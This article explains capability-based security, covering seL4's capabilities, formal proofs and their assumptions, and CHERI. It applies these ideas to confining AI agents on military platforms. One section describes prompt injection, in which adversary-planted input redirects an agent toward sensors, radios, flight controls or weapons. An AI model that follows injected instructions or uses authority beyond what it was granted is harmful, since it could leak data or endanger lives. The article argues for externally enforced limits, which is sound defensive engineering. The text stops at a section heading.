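# seL4 and CHERI on military platforms: capability security and its use for confining AI agents

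## What is a capability in computer security?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource, such as a file, a region of memory or a radio, and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program can use the resource only if it holds the token, and only for those operations. Mainstream systems such as Windows and Linux instead mostly decide what a program may access based on the user it is running for.

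Two current systems build on this idea. seL4 is a small operating-system core that uses capabilities to control what each program can access. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that uses capabilities inside a program. They serve as the program's pointers, the values it uses to find things in memory, and the hardware checks them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded work on both. Military aircraft and vehicles run a lot of software whose security nobody can fully guarantee, and that software can now include AI models that choose their own actions.

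### Access lists and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, compares access control lists and capabilities to everyday checks. An access control list, or access list, works like a shop clerk's list of credit customers. The clerk looks at a customer's driving licence and then looks for the name on the list. Similarly, the system keeps a list for each resource of the users who may use it and what each of them may do. A capability works more like the key to a locked door, since whoever has the key can get in without having their name checked against a list.

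Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions, but they differ in what a program can attempt. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, the opening chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 book *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, shows permissions in a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource. Each column is an access list. The column for a mailbox might show that Fred may send, Sandy may send and receive, and Molly may send. Each row is a capability list, so Fred's row has a token for sending to the mailbox and tokens for a couple of files. With access lists, a program can name any file on the machine, and the system then allows or refuses the operation, whereas with capabilities a program can name only the things for which it already holds a token.

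A capability consists of an identifier for one object and a set of rights over it. A program refers to a capability by its position in a list, and the operating system or the hardware handles the underlying bits. If a program could edit those bits, it could give itself access to anything. A program can usually make a weaker capability from one it holds, for example read-only from read-write, and pass it to another program. Making a weaker capability this way is called attenuation.

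Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out a drawback of key-like tokens. The system checking a token has no record of how its holder got it, so it can be hard to establish afterwards who was accountable for an action. They observed that most real systems combine tokens with lists, using lists where people log in and tokens underneath. The Linux feature named "capabilities" is a set of coarse, system-wide permissions and has little to do with the tokens described here.

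### Where the idea came from

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's book. Machines from Burroughs and Rice University already addressed memory in a somewhat similar way. Dennis and Van Horn were designing, on paper, the supervisor program for a computer that many people would use at once, and they wanted a single mechanism for sharing, protection and debugging. In their design, every running process pointed to a list of capabilities, the C-list, and could access only what was on it. A process could start a subordinate process, which began with an empty list. The parent could copy any of its own capabilities into that list and remove them later. A programmer could therefore debug an untested procedure by running it with only a few capabilities, so that a mistake would not destroy everything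 else the programmer owned.

MIT built the first system of this kind on a modified PDP-1 minicomputer, which students used until the mid-1970s. In 1967 a group at the University of Chicago began building a machine with capabilities in the hardware as well, but never finished it. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* traces seL4's protection scheme to the work of Dennis and Van Horn, the CAP computer built at Cambridge, and two later operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS.

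### Ambient authority and least privilege

On an ordinary computer, a program runs with the permissions of the user who started it, whether or not it needs them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user is running the program.

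In this setting, authority means everything a program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. Elkaduwe and colleagues describe a program that has permission to write to a second program, which has permission to write to a third. Data from the first can reach the third, although no permission connects them directly.

The standard remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. They gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. The principle limits the damage from an error or accident. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects that a privilege was misused.

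Ambient authority makes least privilege hard to achieve. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) gives the example of a user, Alice, who wants to process one file with a program downloaded from the internet. On Linux the program can normally open any file that Alice can open, and administrators resort to workarounds such as containers to restrict it. In a capability system Alice starts the program with two capabilities, one for reading the input file and one for writing the output file, and the program can open nothing else.

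### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told it as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues had also set it up to collect statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX named STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a permission called the "home files license", which covered every file in its home directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system,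 which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say what the programmers should have done. They could have made the compiler refuse file names in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. A ban on SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate right to write in it, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. A ban on BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy noted that the code was correct when written and became wrong once the compiler received its extra permission. Meanwhile, the system's general rule for when a program may open a file had grown to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

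Hardy traced the problem to the compiler being a deputy with two masters. It had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, but no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. This would have stopped the attack on BILL, because the compiler could have opened the debugging file using only the user's authority, which did not cover BILL. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting.

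In a capability system, the compiler holds its own capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the user's capability to write debugging output. A user without permission to write to BILL has no capability for it to pass, and typing the file's name has no effect. The capability both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it, so the identification and the permission cannot come from different people. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

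Access lists can be made to handle a single known case of the confused deputy, as the hat-switching call shows, so Heiser, who helped to create seL4, goes too far when he calls the problem unsolvable with them. The better argument is that each such repair covers one situation and leaves the programmer to anticipate the next, while a capability system handles all of them in the same way. Capabilities don't rule out badly written deputies, however. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still use the wrong one. To avoid this, the compiler has to keep track of which capability it received for which purpose, which a capability system allows but doesn't guarantee.

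### Passing capabilities on and taking them back

Programs can pass capabilities to one another, which could let secrets leak. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a pure capability system could not enforce the military rules for classified information, under which a program may read only at or below its clearance and write only at or above it. Suppose Alice has a low clearance and Bob has a high one. Alice has a capability for writing to a low-level area of memory, and she stores it in that same area. Bob is allowed to read there, so he can take the capability and use it to copy secrets from the high level to the low one.

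Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works where a program can store a capability as if it were ordinary data. But most capability systems keep the two apart, so Bob's right to read data does not let him obtain capabilities, and the attack fails. A program in these systems can pass a capability only through a channel it already has permission to use. Capabilities are unlike door keys in this respect, since people can copy a key and give it to anyone. To keep authority from an untrusted program, a designer leaves out any path by which the authority could reach it.

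A capability can be revoked, or taken back, though critics long held that this was impossible. The oldest method, from 1974, uses a forwarder. Alice gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, which relays his requests to the real resource, and she keeps the ability to switch it off. When she does, neither Bob's capability nor any copy he has passed on can reach the resource.

### Kernels, proofs and memory

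The security that capabilities provide depends on whatever enforces them. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. In Linux it is very large, because it includes the whole kernel, which has around 20 million lines of source code. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a serious flaw in any of those lines can expose everything else.

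A microkernel is a small kernel that provides only isolation, scheduling and communication, and leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with roughly ten thousand lines of code. Heiser cites a study in which his own group examined known critical Linux compromises and found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to below critical severity. Engineers can still run Linux on a microkernel in a virtual machine, a software environment that runs a whole operating system as an isolated guest.

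A kernel of that size is small enough for formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a written specification. The proof covers only what is in the specification and depends on stated assumptions, such as the processor behaving as its manual describes.

CHERI starts from a different weakness, the lack of guaranteed memory safety in C and C++. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to, within bounds and while that memory is still allocated. Norton (2016), in *Hardware support for compartmentalisation*, a dissertation on CHERI, identifies the lack of it as the cause of many real attacks. Since some flaws will always remain, Norton also argues for dividing programs into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. He compares this to the *Titanic*, which could survive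 the flooding of four of its sixteen compartments. The iceberg opened five, and water then spilled over the tops of the walls. How much compartments protect a program similarly depends on where the boundaries are placed and how strong they are.

### Why an AI agent's authority matters

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, the model might receive a camera image and a radio message and respond by choosing a tool that turns the camera or sends a reply. A separate program then performs the action, so what the agent can do depends on both the model's ability and the tools' authority.

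On a military platform, those tools may give access to sensors, radios and weapons. An agent that can read the cameras and also use the radio could disclose the images or the aircraft's location. It could lose the aircraft if it had access to the flight controls, or kill someone if it had access to a weapon.

Such an agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and a more difficult one than a compiler. Its authority comes from the operator, but its instructions can come from anything it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an agent's input so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions, and on a platform in the field the adversary controls some of that input. Hardy's colleagues could read the compiler's code and find the line that wrote the file, but no comparable line in an AI model determines how it will respond to a message nobody anticipated. This is a reason to limit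 what the agent can reach, and to enforce the limit outside the model.

Some limits of this kind are much older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys where one would be too dangerous. One of their examples was nuclear weapons that launch only if two people each give the correct order. An agent that holds only one of the two keys cannot launch a weapon by itself, even if someone has completely deceived it.

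## How does seL4 control what a program may do?

seL4 limits a program by limiting which capabilities it holds. A program needs a capability for every service it requests from the kernel, with one small exception. Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, describe a call named Yield, which lets a program give up the rest of its turn on the processor without presenting a capability. A program with no capabilities can calculate in the memory it starts with, but it can't send a message, use a new device or obtain more memory.

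### Objects and rights

Every seL4 capability refers to something the kernel manages, usually a kernel object. Heiser lists ten types of object. A thread control block represents a thread, which is a single sequence of instructions that the processor can run. A frame is a block of physical memory, and an address space determines which frames a program can reach. Threads exchange messages through endpoints. A CNode stores capabilities, and untyped memory is memory not yet in use. The remaining types are for replies, signals, hardware interrupts and processor time.

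A capability for an endpoint can carry up to four rights. Read lets the holder receive messages, and Write lets it send them. Grant lets it attach capabilities to a message. GrantReply is a weaker version of Grant that covers only the temporary capability a receiver needs to reply. For memory, Read and Write have their ordinary meanings. Some types of object have no separate rights. For example, any program with a capability for a thread control block can suspend that thread or rewrite its registers, so designers have to be careful about which programs get one.

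### How the kernel finds a capability

A CNode is a table of slots, each of which is empty or holds one capability. A slot can hold a capability for another CNode, so CNodes can be linked together. A thread's control block records where its first CNode is. The capabilities the thread can reach from there make up its capability space, or CSpace, which does the same job as Dennis and Van Horn's C-list.

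When a program makes a system call, it identifies the capability by a number. Elkaduwe and colleagues give the example of a thread that asks to send a message using the number FA10, written in hexadecimal. The kernel then takes these steps:

1. It looks in the control block of the running thread and finds the first CNode.
2. It uses the first half of the number, FA, to pick a slot in that table. The slot holds a capability for a second CNode.
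3. It uses the second half, 10, to pick a slot in the second table, where it finds a capability for an endpoint.
4. It checks that this capability includes the right to send, and then handles the message.

If the slot is empty, the lookup fails. seL4's *Capabilities* tutorial demonstrates this with a program that tries to change its own priority using the last slot in its table, which is empty. The kernel reports an attempt to use a "null cap". Once the learner copies the right capability into that slot, the same line of code works.

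### Why a program cannot forge a capability

A program handles only the slot number. The number isn't secret, but guessing other numbers gives the program no extra access, because the kernel looks them up in the program's own CSpace. FA10 might refer to a radio driver in one program and to an empty slot in another.

The capability itself stays in the CNode, in memory that programs can't read or write directly. A program with a capability for a CNode can ask the kernel to copy or delete entries, but the kernel applies its rules and makes the change. To forge an entry, a program would need the CNode's memory mapped into its address space as ordinary data. The kernel prevents this by using each piece of memory for only one type of object at a time.

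This is also why Boebert's attack fails on seL4. Alice could only leave Bob a slot number, which in his CSpace refers to whatever capability he already has in that slot. All of this relies on the kernel's code being correct, which the proofs in the next section address.

### Messages and badges

Threads send each other messages through an endpoint. The sender waits until another thread is ready to receive the message, and the kernel then copies the contents across. Neither thread gains access to the other's memory.

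Several programs may send to the same endpoint, so the receiver needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Whoever sets up the system can attach a number, called a badge, to each sender's capability. The kernel delivers the badge with every message. A sender can put a false name in the message itself, but it can't change or remove the badge. Because the badge identifies the capability rather than the program, if one program shares its capability with another, their messages carry the same badge.

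Services such as file storage also work through endpoints. A file server can use a different badge for each file a client has opened. The client can't detect what is on the other side of the endpoint, so, as Heiser points out, a designer can put a security monitor between the client and the server to examine each request and pass on only the valid ones.

A client that needs a reply uses Call, a version of send. The kernel gives the server a reply capability, which works only once and only for replying to the waiting client. The server can therefore answer clients without a permanent way to contact them.

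### Copying, weakening and passing on

A program can copy a capability or mint a new one from it. seL4 attenuates capabilities by minting, which can also add a badge. If a program asks for more rights than the original has, the kernel silently reduces the request to match. Copying and minting require a capability for the CNode that will hold the result, so a program without one can use its capabilities but can't rearrange or duplicate them.

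A program needs the Grant right on the endpoint to pass a capability to another program in a message. The receiver gets a copy in a slot it has chosen, and the sender keeps the original. If the sender lacks the Grant right, the kernel delivers the words of the message without the capability. A designer can therefore let two programs exchange messages while preventing the first from sharing its capabilities with the second.

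The kernel uses a capability derivation tree to track which capabilities were derived from which. This makes revocation possible without the forwarder that older designs used. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes all capabilities derived from it, in every CSpace, but keeps the original.

### Who allocates memory

Most kernels allocate memory for their own records as programs make requests, so a hostile program can harm others by making requests until the kernel runs out of memory. At boot, seL4 reserves the memory it needs for itself and gives the rest to the first program that runs, as capabilities for untyped memory. After it has started, seL4 never allocates memory on its own.

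A program with a capability to untyped memory can "retype" part of that memory into objects, such as a thread control block, an endpoint or frames, and receives full rights over them. It can also split off a smaller piece of the untyped memory and give it to another program. The kernel marks how much of each region is in use and refuses any request that doesn't fit in the rest. A program that creates thousands of threads therefore uses up only its own share of memory.

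To reuse a region, its owner revokes the original untyped capability. This deletes every capability for the objects inside, and the owner can then retype the memory from the beginning.

*Microkernel Construction*, a lecture on seL4's design (Reusch, Hille and colleagues, 2026), lists more complicated programs and more fragmented memory as drawbacks of the arrangement. In return, a program's capabilities determine how much memory it can use.

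Newer configurations of the kernel control processor time in a similar way. A scheduling context gives a thread a budget, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10. The budget is a maximum, not a guarantee, because higher-priority threads run first.

### An example with two threads

Suppose that thread A interprets messages from a ground station, and thread B controls the motor that turns a camera. A should be able to ask B to turn the camera and do nothing else. A third program, the manager, sets this up:

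1. The manager retypes some untyped memory into an endpoint and receives a capability with all rights.
2. From this it mints a second capability with all rights and the badge 7, and keeps it.
3. It copies the badged capability into A's CNode with only the Write right.
4. It copies the original, unbadged capability into B's CNode with only the Read right.

B also has access to the memory addresses that control the motor. A has its own program memory and a limited budget of processor time, but its only capability is the one for sending, so it has no capability for its own CNode.

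| What A tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send a message | B receives the contents and the badge 7 |
| Receive from the endpoint | The kernel raises a fault, and A stops unless a fault handler restarts it |
| Attach a capability to a message | B receives the contents without the capability |
| Use Call to ask for an answer | B receives the message, but the kernel suspends A, which has no right to a reply |
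| Mint a capability with more rights or another badge | The request fails, because A has no capability for a CNode |
| Read or write B's memory, or the motor's | The processor blocks the access and the kernel raises a fault |
| Use some other slot number | The lookup finds no capability |

A can still affect B. It determines what B reads next, and it can keep B busy by sending messages as fast as its budget allows. It can also turn the camera if B acts on those messages. A therefore has more authority than its one capability suggests, and how much more depends on how B is written. For example, B might refuse to point the camera outside a certain range, but seL4 can't make that check because it has no information about cameras.

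B's code might also have a flaw that lets an attacker who controls A take over B by sending it a carefully constructed message. The attacker would then control the motor directly, without B's checks. They still couldn't use the radio or the flight controls, because neither thread has a capability that leads to them.

### Revoking A's capability

If the manager decides that A is misbehaving, it revokes the badged capability it kept in step 2. The kernel then deletes A's capability and any copies of it, so A's next attempt to send fails because the slot is empty. B can still receive, and other programs with different badges can still send to it. A tutorial at IEEE SecDev (2020), a conference on secure development, describes the same response when a monitor catches a thread behaving maliciously.

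The manager can remove all of A's access without affecting other senders only because it prepared for this. If it had minted A's capability straight into A's CNode and kept only the original from step 1, revoking that original would also have deleted B's capability and every other sender's. Deleting only the entry in A's CNode would have left any copies working.

Revocation also does not cancel messages that A has already sent. If one is still waiting at the endpoint, cancelling it takes a separate kernel operation, which removes waiting messages that carry a given badge. Neither operation undoes the effects of messages that B has already received, such as turning the camera.

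Revoking a capability that has many copies can take a while. Reusch and colleagues explain that seL4 does this in small steps so it can respond promptly to hardware interrupts. If an interrupt arrives, the kernel stops after the current step and continues later. Until revocation finishes, some copies may still work.

### Building a system from boxes and arrows

Very few people build a whole system this way by hand. Heiser compares seL4 to assembly language, the notation just above machine code, and notes that even a simple system of five components needs hundreds or thousands of kernel objects. Designers instead draw the components as boxes and the permitted channels between them as arrows, and software tools work out the capabilities.

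CAmkES and its successor, Microkit, are frameworks for building seL4 systems whose structure stays fixed while they run. With CAmkES, the designer declares the components and their connections, and the framework generates the code that joins them. Heiser now recommends Microkit because CAmkES is harder to build with and slows systems down. A third framework, Genode, allows the structure to change at run time, but Heiser says it has no comparable assurance case.

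Microkit calls a component a protection domain. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit*, each one combines an address space, a CSpace, a thread, a scheduling context and an object for receiving signals. Components can share regions of memory, and a channel connects exactly two of them. A system can have at most 63 components, according to seL4's *Microkit User Manual*. A component refers to a channel by a number and cannot name a component it shares no channel with. A component can also manage a virtual machine, and a designer can confine all of Linux inside it.

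Components on a channel can signal each other, or one can call a procedure in the other. A component may call only components of higher priority, so two components can't wait for each other forever. The caller has to wait for the procedure to finish, and the current version of Microkit doesn't enforce a time limit. A critical component therefore shouldn't call one that an attacker might control.

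The camera example would need two components, one channel, and a region of memory for the motor's controls that only B can access. The designer specifies these in XML, a structured text format. A tool translates the XML into a description in capDL, the capability distribution language. This description lists every kernel object in the system and the contents of every slot in every CNode. For the camera example, it would show that A's table holds a capability for the channel but none that gives access to the motor's controls.

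At boot, the kernel starts a single program and gives it capabilities for all the resources the kernel manages. In a Microkit system, this program is the initialiser. It uses untyped memory to create the objects listed in the capDL description, then puts the capabilities listed for each component into that component's CNode, so each component starts with only the authority the description specifies.

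A reviewer can therefore learn a good deal from the description alone. In Heiser's example system, a virtual machine running Linux handles the network, and its only channel leads to an encryption component. The description shows, without the reviewer reading any Linux code, that the other components' data has to pass through encryption before it reaches Linux. But any mistake in the description carries over to the system. For example, if the designer adds a channel by accident, the tools will create it and the kernel will allow messages through it.

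The translation could also introduce errors. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Kocsis, Paturel and colleagues, 2023) reports on verifying Microkit's library and the step from the system description to capDL. In January 2025 Heiser described the proofs about Microkit and capDL as incomplete and based on an older version of Microkit.

A fixed structure is easier to review, but it makes revocation less convenient. Microkit's standard library has no call for revoking a channel. If the designer makes A a child of another component, that parent can stop or restart A, but this interrupts everything A does, not just its messages to B. To withdraw only one capability, the designer has to give some component additional capabilities and program it with seL4's own calls.

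## What has been proved about seL4, and under what assumptions?

Since 2009, researchers have proved theorems that rule out mistakes in most of the seL4 kernel's code, such as miscopying a capability and so giving a program rights that its designer withheld. Each theorem applies to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, and depends on assumptions about the hardware and how engineers set up the system.

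### Functional correctness

The first theorem, functional correctness, is that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The other theorems build on it. The specification describes every system call in mathematical logic. It defines which states may follow each possible kernel state, but not how the code reaches them. For example, the specification can treat the capability derivation tree as a mathematical relation between slots, while the C code stores it as a linked list in memory.

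The method of proof is called refinement. A program refines a specification if everything the program can do is something the specification permits. If B(X) is the set of all possible behaviours of X, the theorem is:

B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

To prove that the C code follows its specification, the seL4 team first defined which states of the code correspond to which states of the specification. They then showed, for each kernel operation, that if the two start in corresponding states, any step the C code takes has a matching step in the specification, and the two end in corresponding states. Because this holds for every step, it holds for a run of any length. The team worked in two stages, with a more detailed model of the kernel between the specification and the C code.

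The program Isabelle/HOL checked the proof. Its users write "sorry" in place of a proof they have not completed, and the program then assumes the statement is true. The team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

C does not define the result of some mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array. The specification does not allow undefined behaviour, so the team had to prove that the kernel never makes these mistakes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* therefore lists buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks among the errors that the verified code cannot contain.

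A specification can still permit something its users would not want. *The Proof*, an archived page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The security theorems reduce this risk by showing that the specification has properties users care about. Because the C code refines the specification, it has those properties too.

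### Authority confinement and integrity

Sewell and colleagues proved two security theorems about seL4 in 2011. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) explains both in terms of an access control policy, which lists the components of a system and the authority each one has over the others. The paper uses "authority" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, to cover what a component can do with its own capabilities but not what other components might do in response.

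Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy predicts. Let auth(s) be the authority conferred by all the capabilities in state s, and let P be the policy. If auth(s₀) ⊆ P in the initial state s₀, then auth(s) ⊆ P in every reachable state s.

The policy is an upper limit, so components may still gain and lose capabilities within it. In the camera example, suppose A also had a capability for the radio and the Grant right on its channel to B. A could then pass the radio capability to B, so the policy would have to include B's authority over the radio from the start, even if A never passed it on. A review of the policy therefore also covers every future state of the system.

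The theorem gives little help if a manager component can put new capabilities into A's CNode at any time, because the policy then has to allow for everything the manager might put there. To get a useful limit on A, the designer has to trust the manager or have it give up that power once the system is running.

The integrity theorem guarantees that when a component runs, the only parts of the system state that change are those the policy allows it to modify, including any changes the kernel makes on its behalf. If component A can only send messages to component B, the most A can change is its own state, B's message buffer, and whether B is waiting or ready to run. The theorem doesn't cover what B does after reading the message.

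The third classic security property is availability, meaning that one component cannot deny another the resources it is due. Heiser's *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (2019) argues that availability in seL4 follows from the other results, because components don't share a pool of kernel memory that one of them could use up. It also notes that nobody had yet proved that the scheduler respects priorities, so the result did not guarantee processor time.

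### Confidentiality

A secret can leak to a program that can't read it directly, as Heiser pointed out in *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021), a post on the blog microkerneldude. Suppose one program can make a kernel operation succeed or fail, and another can observe the result. The first could then send the second a secret one bit at a time without sharing any memory. This is called a covert storage channel.

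In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved a stronger property for seL4, called noninterference. To understand it, imagine running the system twice. The two runs are the same except that a component H holds a different secret in each. If the policy allows no information to flow from H to a component L, then L must not be able to tell the runs apart. Writing s ~ t when states s and t look identical to L, and s′ and t′ for the states after H takes a step in each run, the requirement is:

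if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′

When a component that is allowed to send information to L takes a step, the requirement holds if the two runs also look identical to that component.

The full name of the property is intransitive noninterference. "Intransitive" means that the policy can allow information to flow from H to an encryption component and from there to L, but not directly from H to L. This suits the earlier example in which Linux handles the network and data may reach Linux only through encryption. The proof does not show that the encryption component encrypts the data.

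The confidentiality theorem needs a stricter setup than the integrity theorem. It applies only between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs on a fixed schedule. If A and B in the camera example were ordinary threads in one domain, the integrity theorem could apply to them but the confidentiality theorem could not. The confidentiality proof covers covert storage channels inside the kernel but not timing leaks.

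### The compiled kernel and its speed

A processor runs the binary code that a compiler produces from C, and compilers have bugs. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a GCC compiler version that mistranslated the Yield call on RISC-V.

*seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) describes how the team removed the kernel's dependence on the compiler. One tool translates the binary into mathematical functions, using a formal description of the processor's instructions. Another translates the C code into the same form, and automatic solvers then prove that the two have the same meaning. This establishes a second refinement, B(binary) ⊆ B(C code). With the first refinement, it extends the theorems about the specification to the code that the processor runs. The team checks the compiler's output for a particular kernel, so it doesn't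 have to verify GCC itself.

None of these proofs limits how long a system call takes, which matters to a flight controller that has to react within milliseconds. Heiser and colleagues report a separate analysis that found a worst-case execution time, the longest any kernel operation can take, for specific Armv6 processors. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* explains why this result is now out of date. The analysis requires the maximum time for each processor instruction, and Arm stopped publishing those figures for its newer processors. The kernel has also become more complex. The group is redoing the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, but the current kernel has no proven bound on modern Arm chips.

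### What the proofs cost

In 2019 Heiser estimated that the proof took about 12 person-years and 180,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Relating the specification to the intermediate model took about 8 person-years and 120,000 lines. Relating that model to the C code took another 3 person-years and 50,000 lines.

Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimated its cost at $350 to $400 per line of code, or a little over $3 million in total. He compared this with about $100 per line for L4 Pistachio, an earlier research kernel with no such proof, and about $1,000 for Integrity, a commercial kernel sold for high-security systems. If these rough estimates are about right, the proofs made seL4 several times as expensive as ordinary research code but cheaper than a kernel that reaches high assurance by conventional means.

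A microkernel like seL4 is also unusually well suited to verification, because it is small and every system built on it benefits from the same proof. At 20 lines of proof per line of code, verifying Linux's 20 million lines would take about 400 million lines of proof. Even for seL4, verification takes longer than programming, so there are always versions of the kernel in use that have no proof.

### Which versions have which proofs

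The table shows the state of the proofs in late 2026, based on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, its later news, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. "No" means these sources list no finished proof. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is the newer version of the kernel, in which scheduling contexts control processor time.

| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
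|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes (2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | Yes (2026) | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, MCS | In progress | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |
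| Multicore, any processor | No | No | No | No |

The 64-bit Arm result is the most useful of the recent ones, because that version can run Linux in a virtual machine beside critical components. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof in the second half of 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the main difficulty was that the state of a virtual processor, and of the floating-point unit, sits in physical registers that can keep their contents when the kernel switches from one program to another. Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to show that nothing leaks this way.

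Microkit, the framework that Heiser recommends, gives every component a scheduling context and so needs the MCS version. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm therefore don't yet apply to a system built with Microkit. Proofcraft is extending the MCS correctness proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm as part of PROVERS, a DARPA programme. While working on these proofs, Proofcraft found some of the bugs that the developers fixed in July 2026.

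The proofs are also specific to particular circuit boards. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms on which seL4 runs. As of May 2026, the Foundation's list of verified configurations covered seven platforms. Klein is working to extend the proofs to more boards, also under PROVERS.

Multicore is the largest gap, since most modern processors have several cores. When the kernel runs on several cores, two of them may read and change the same data in an unpredictable order. Heiser and colleagues say that seL4 permits many such races for speed, which makes a proof very hard. One alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so each copy resembles the single-core kernel already verified. Proofcraft has listed a verified multikernel among its main projects since 2024. Until someone finishes a multicore proof, a designer has to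 either use one core or give up the full theorems and rely on a version that has had serious bugs. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a flaw that let a program crash the multicore kernel on Arm when it was running virtual machines.

### What the proofs assume

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, the original account of the 2009 proof, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Binary verification has since removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the remaining assumptions.

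The proofs exclude some of the kernel's own code, namely about 340 lines of assembly on Arm that handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware control, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel when the machine boots. They assume that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent initial state, and that it manages the processor's caches correctly.

A second assumption of the proofs is that no device overwrites the kernel. Network cards and many other devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The address spaces that confine programs don't confine these devices, so a malicious driver could make its device overwrite the kernel. The Foundation concludes that the drivers of such devices need verification too. Many processors have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach, and engineers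 can use it with seL4, but as of May 2026 no verified configuration took it into account. On a drone, the driver for a camera or radio that uses DMA may therefore belong to the trusted computing base, even if the designer has isolated it as a component.

The security theorems also assume a correct configuration. For example, the integrity theorem offers no protection between two components that can write to each other's memory. The initialiser also has to set up exactly what the capDL description lists. Klein and colleagues reported a proof that it does, but for a detailed model of the initialiser, not its code. In 2020 verification of the code was under way. The Foundation now lists verified initialisation for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm board.

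The proofs also assume that mathematical logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checks them correctly. The Foundation considers these assumptions much less likely to cause problems than those about hardware and low-level code, and the record supports this. The Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code.

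Those defects can be serious even in a verified version of the kernel. In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw that had affected all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm without virtual machine support, including verified ones. A program with the necessary capabilities could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs had not ruled this out because they assume that cache operations work correctly. Components built with Microkit or CAmkES don't receive the necessary capabilities, but any component with untyped memory could have created a thread that had them.

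The same release also fixed a flaw on Arm, where the kernel failed to keep a register separate when it switched between virtual machines. This flaw also affected verified versions. A third flaw, in the unverified x86 support for virtual machines, could have let an attacker run code with the kernel's full control of the machine. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, to which the AI company Anthropic contributed bug reports. The proofs therefore cover most, but not all, of the code in a verified version of seL4.

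### When the hardware breaks isolation

seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, including how it finds data in memory. InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (August 2026) reported a finding by the security researcher Christopher Domas that shows what can happen when this assumption fails.

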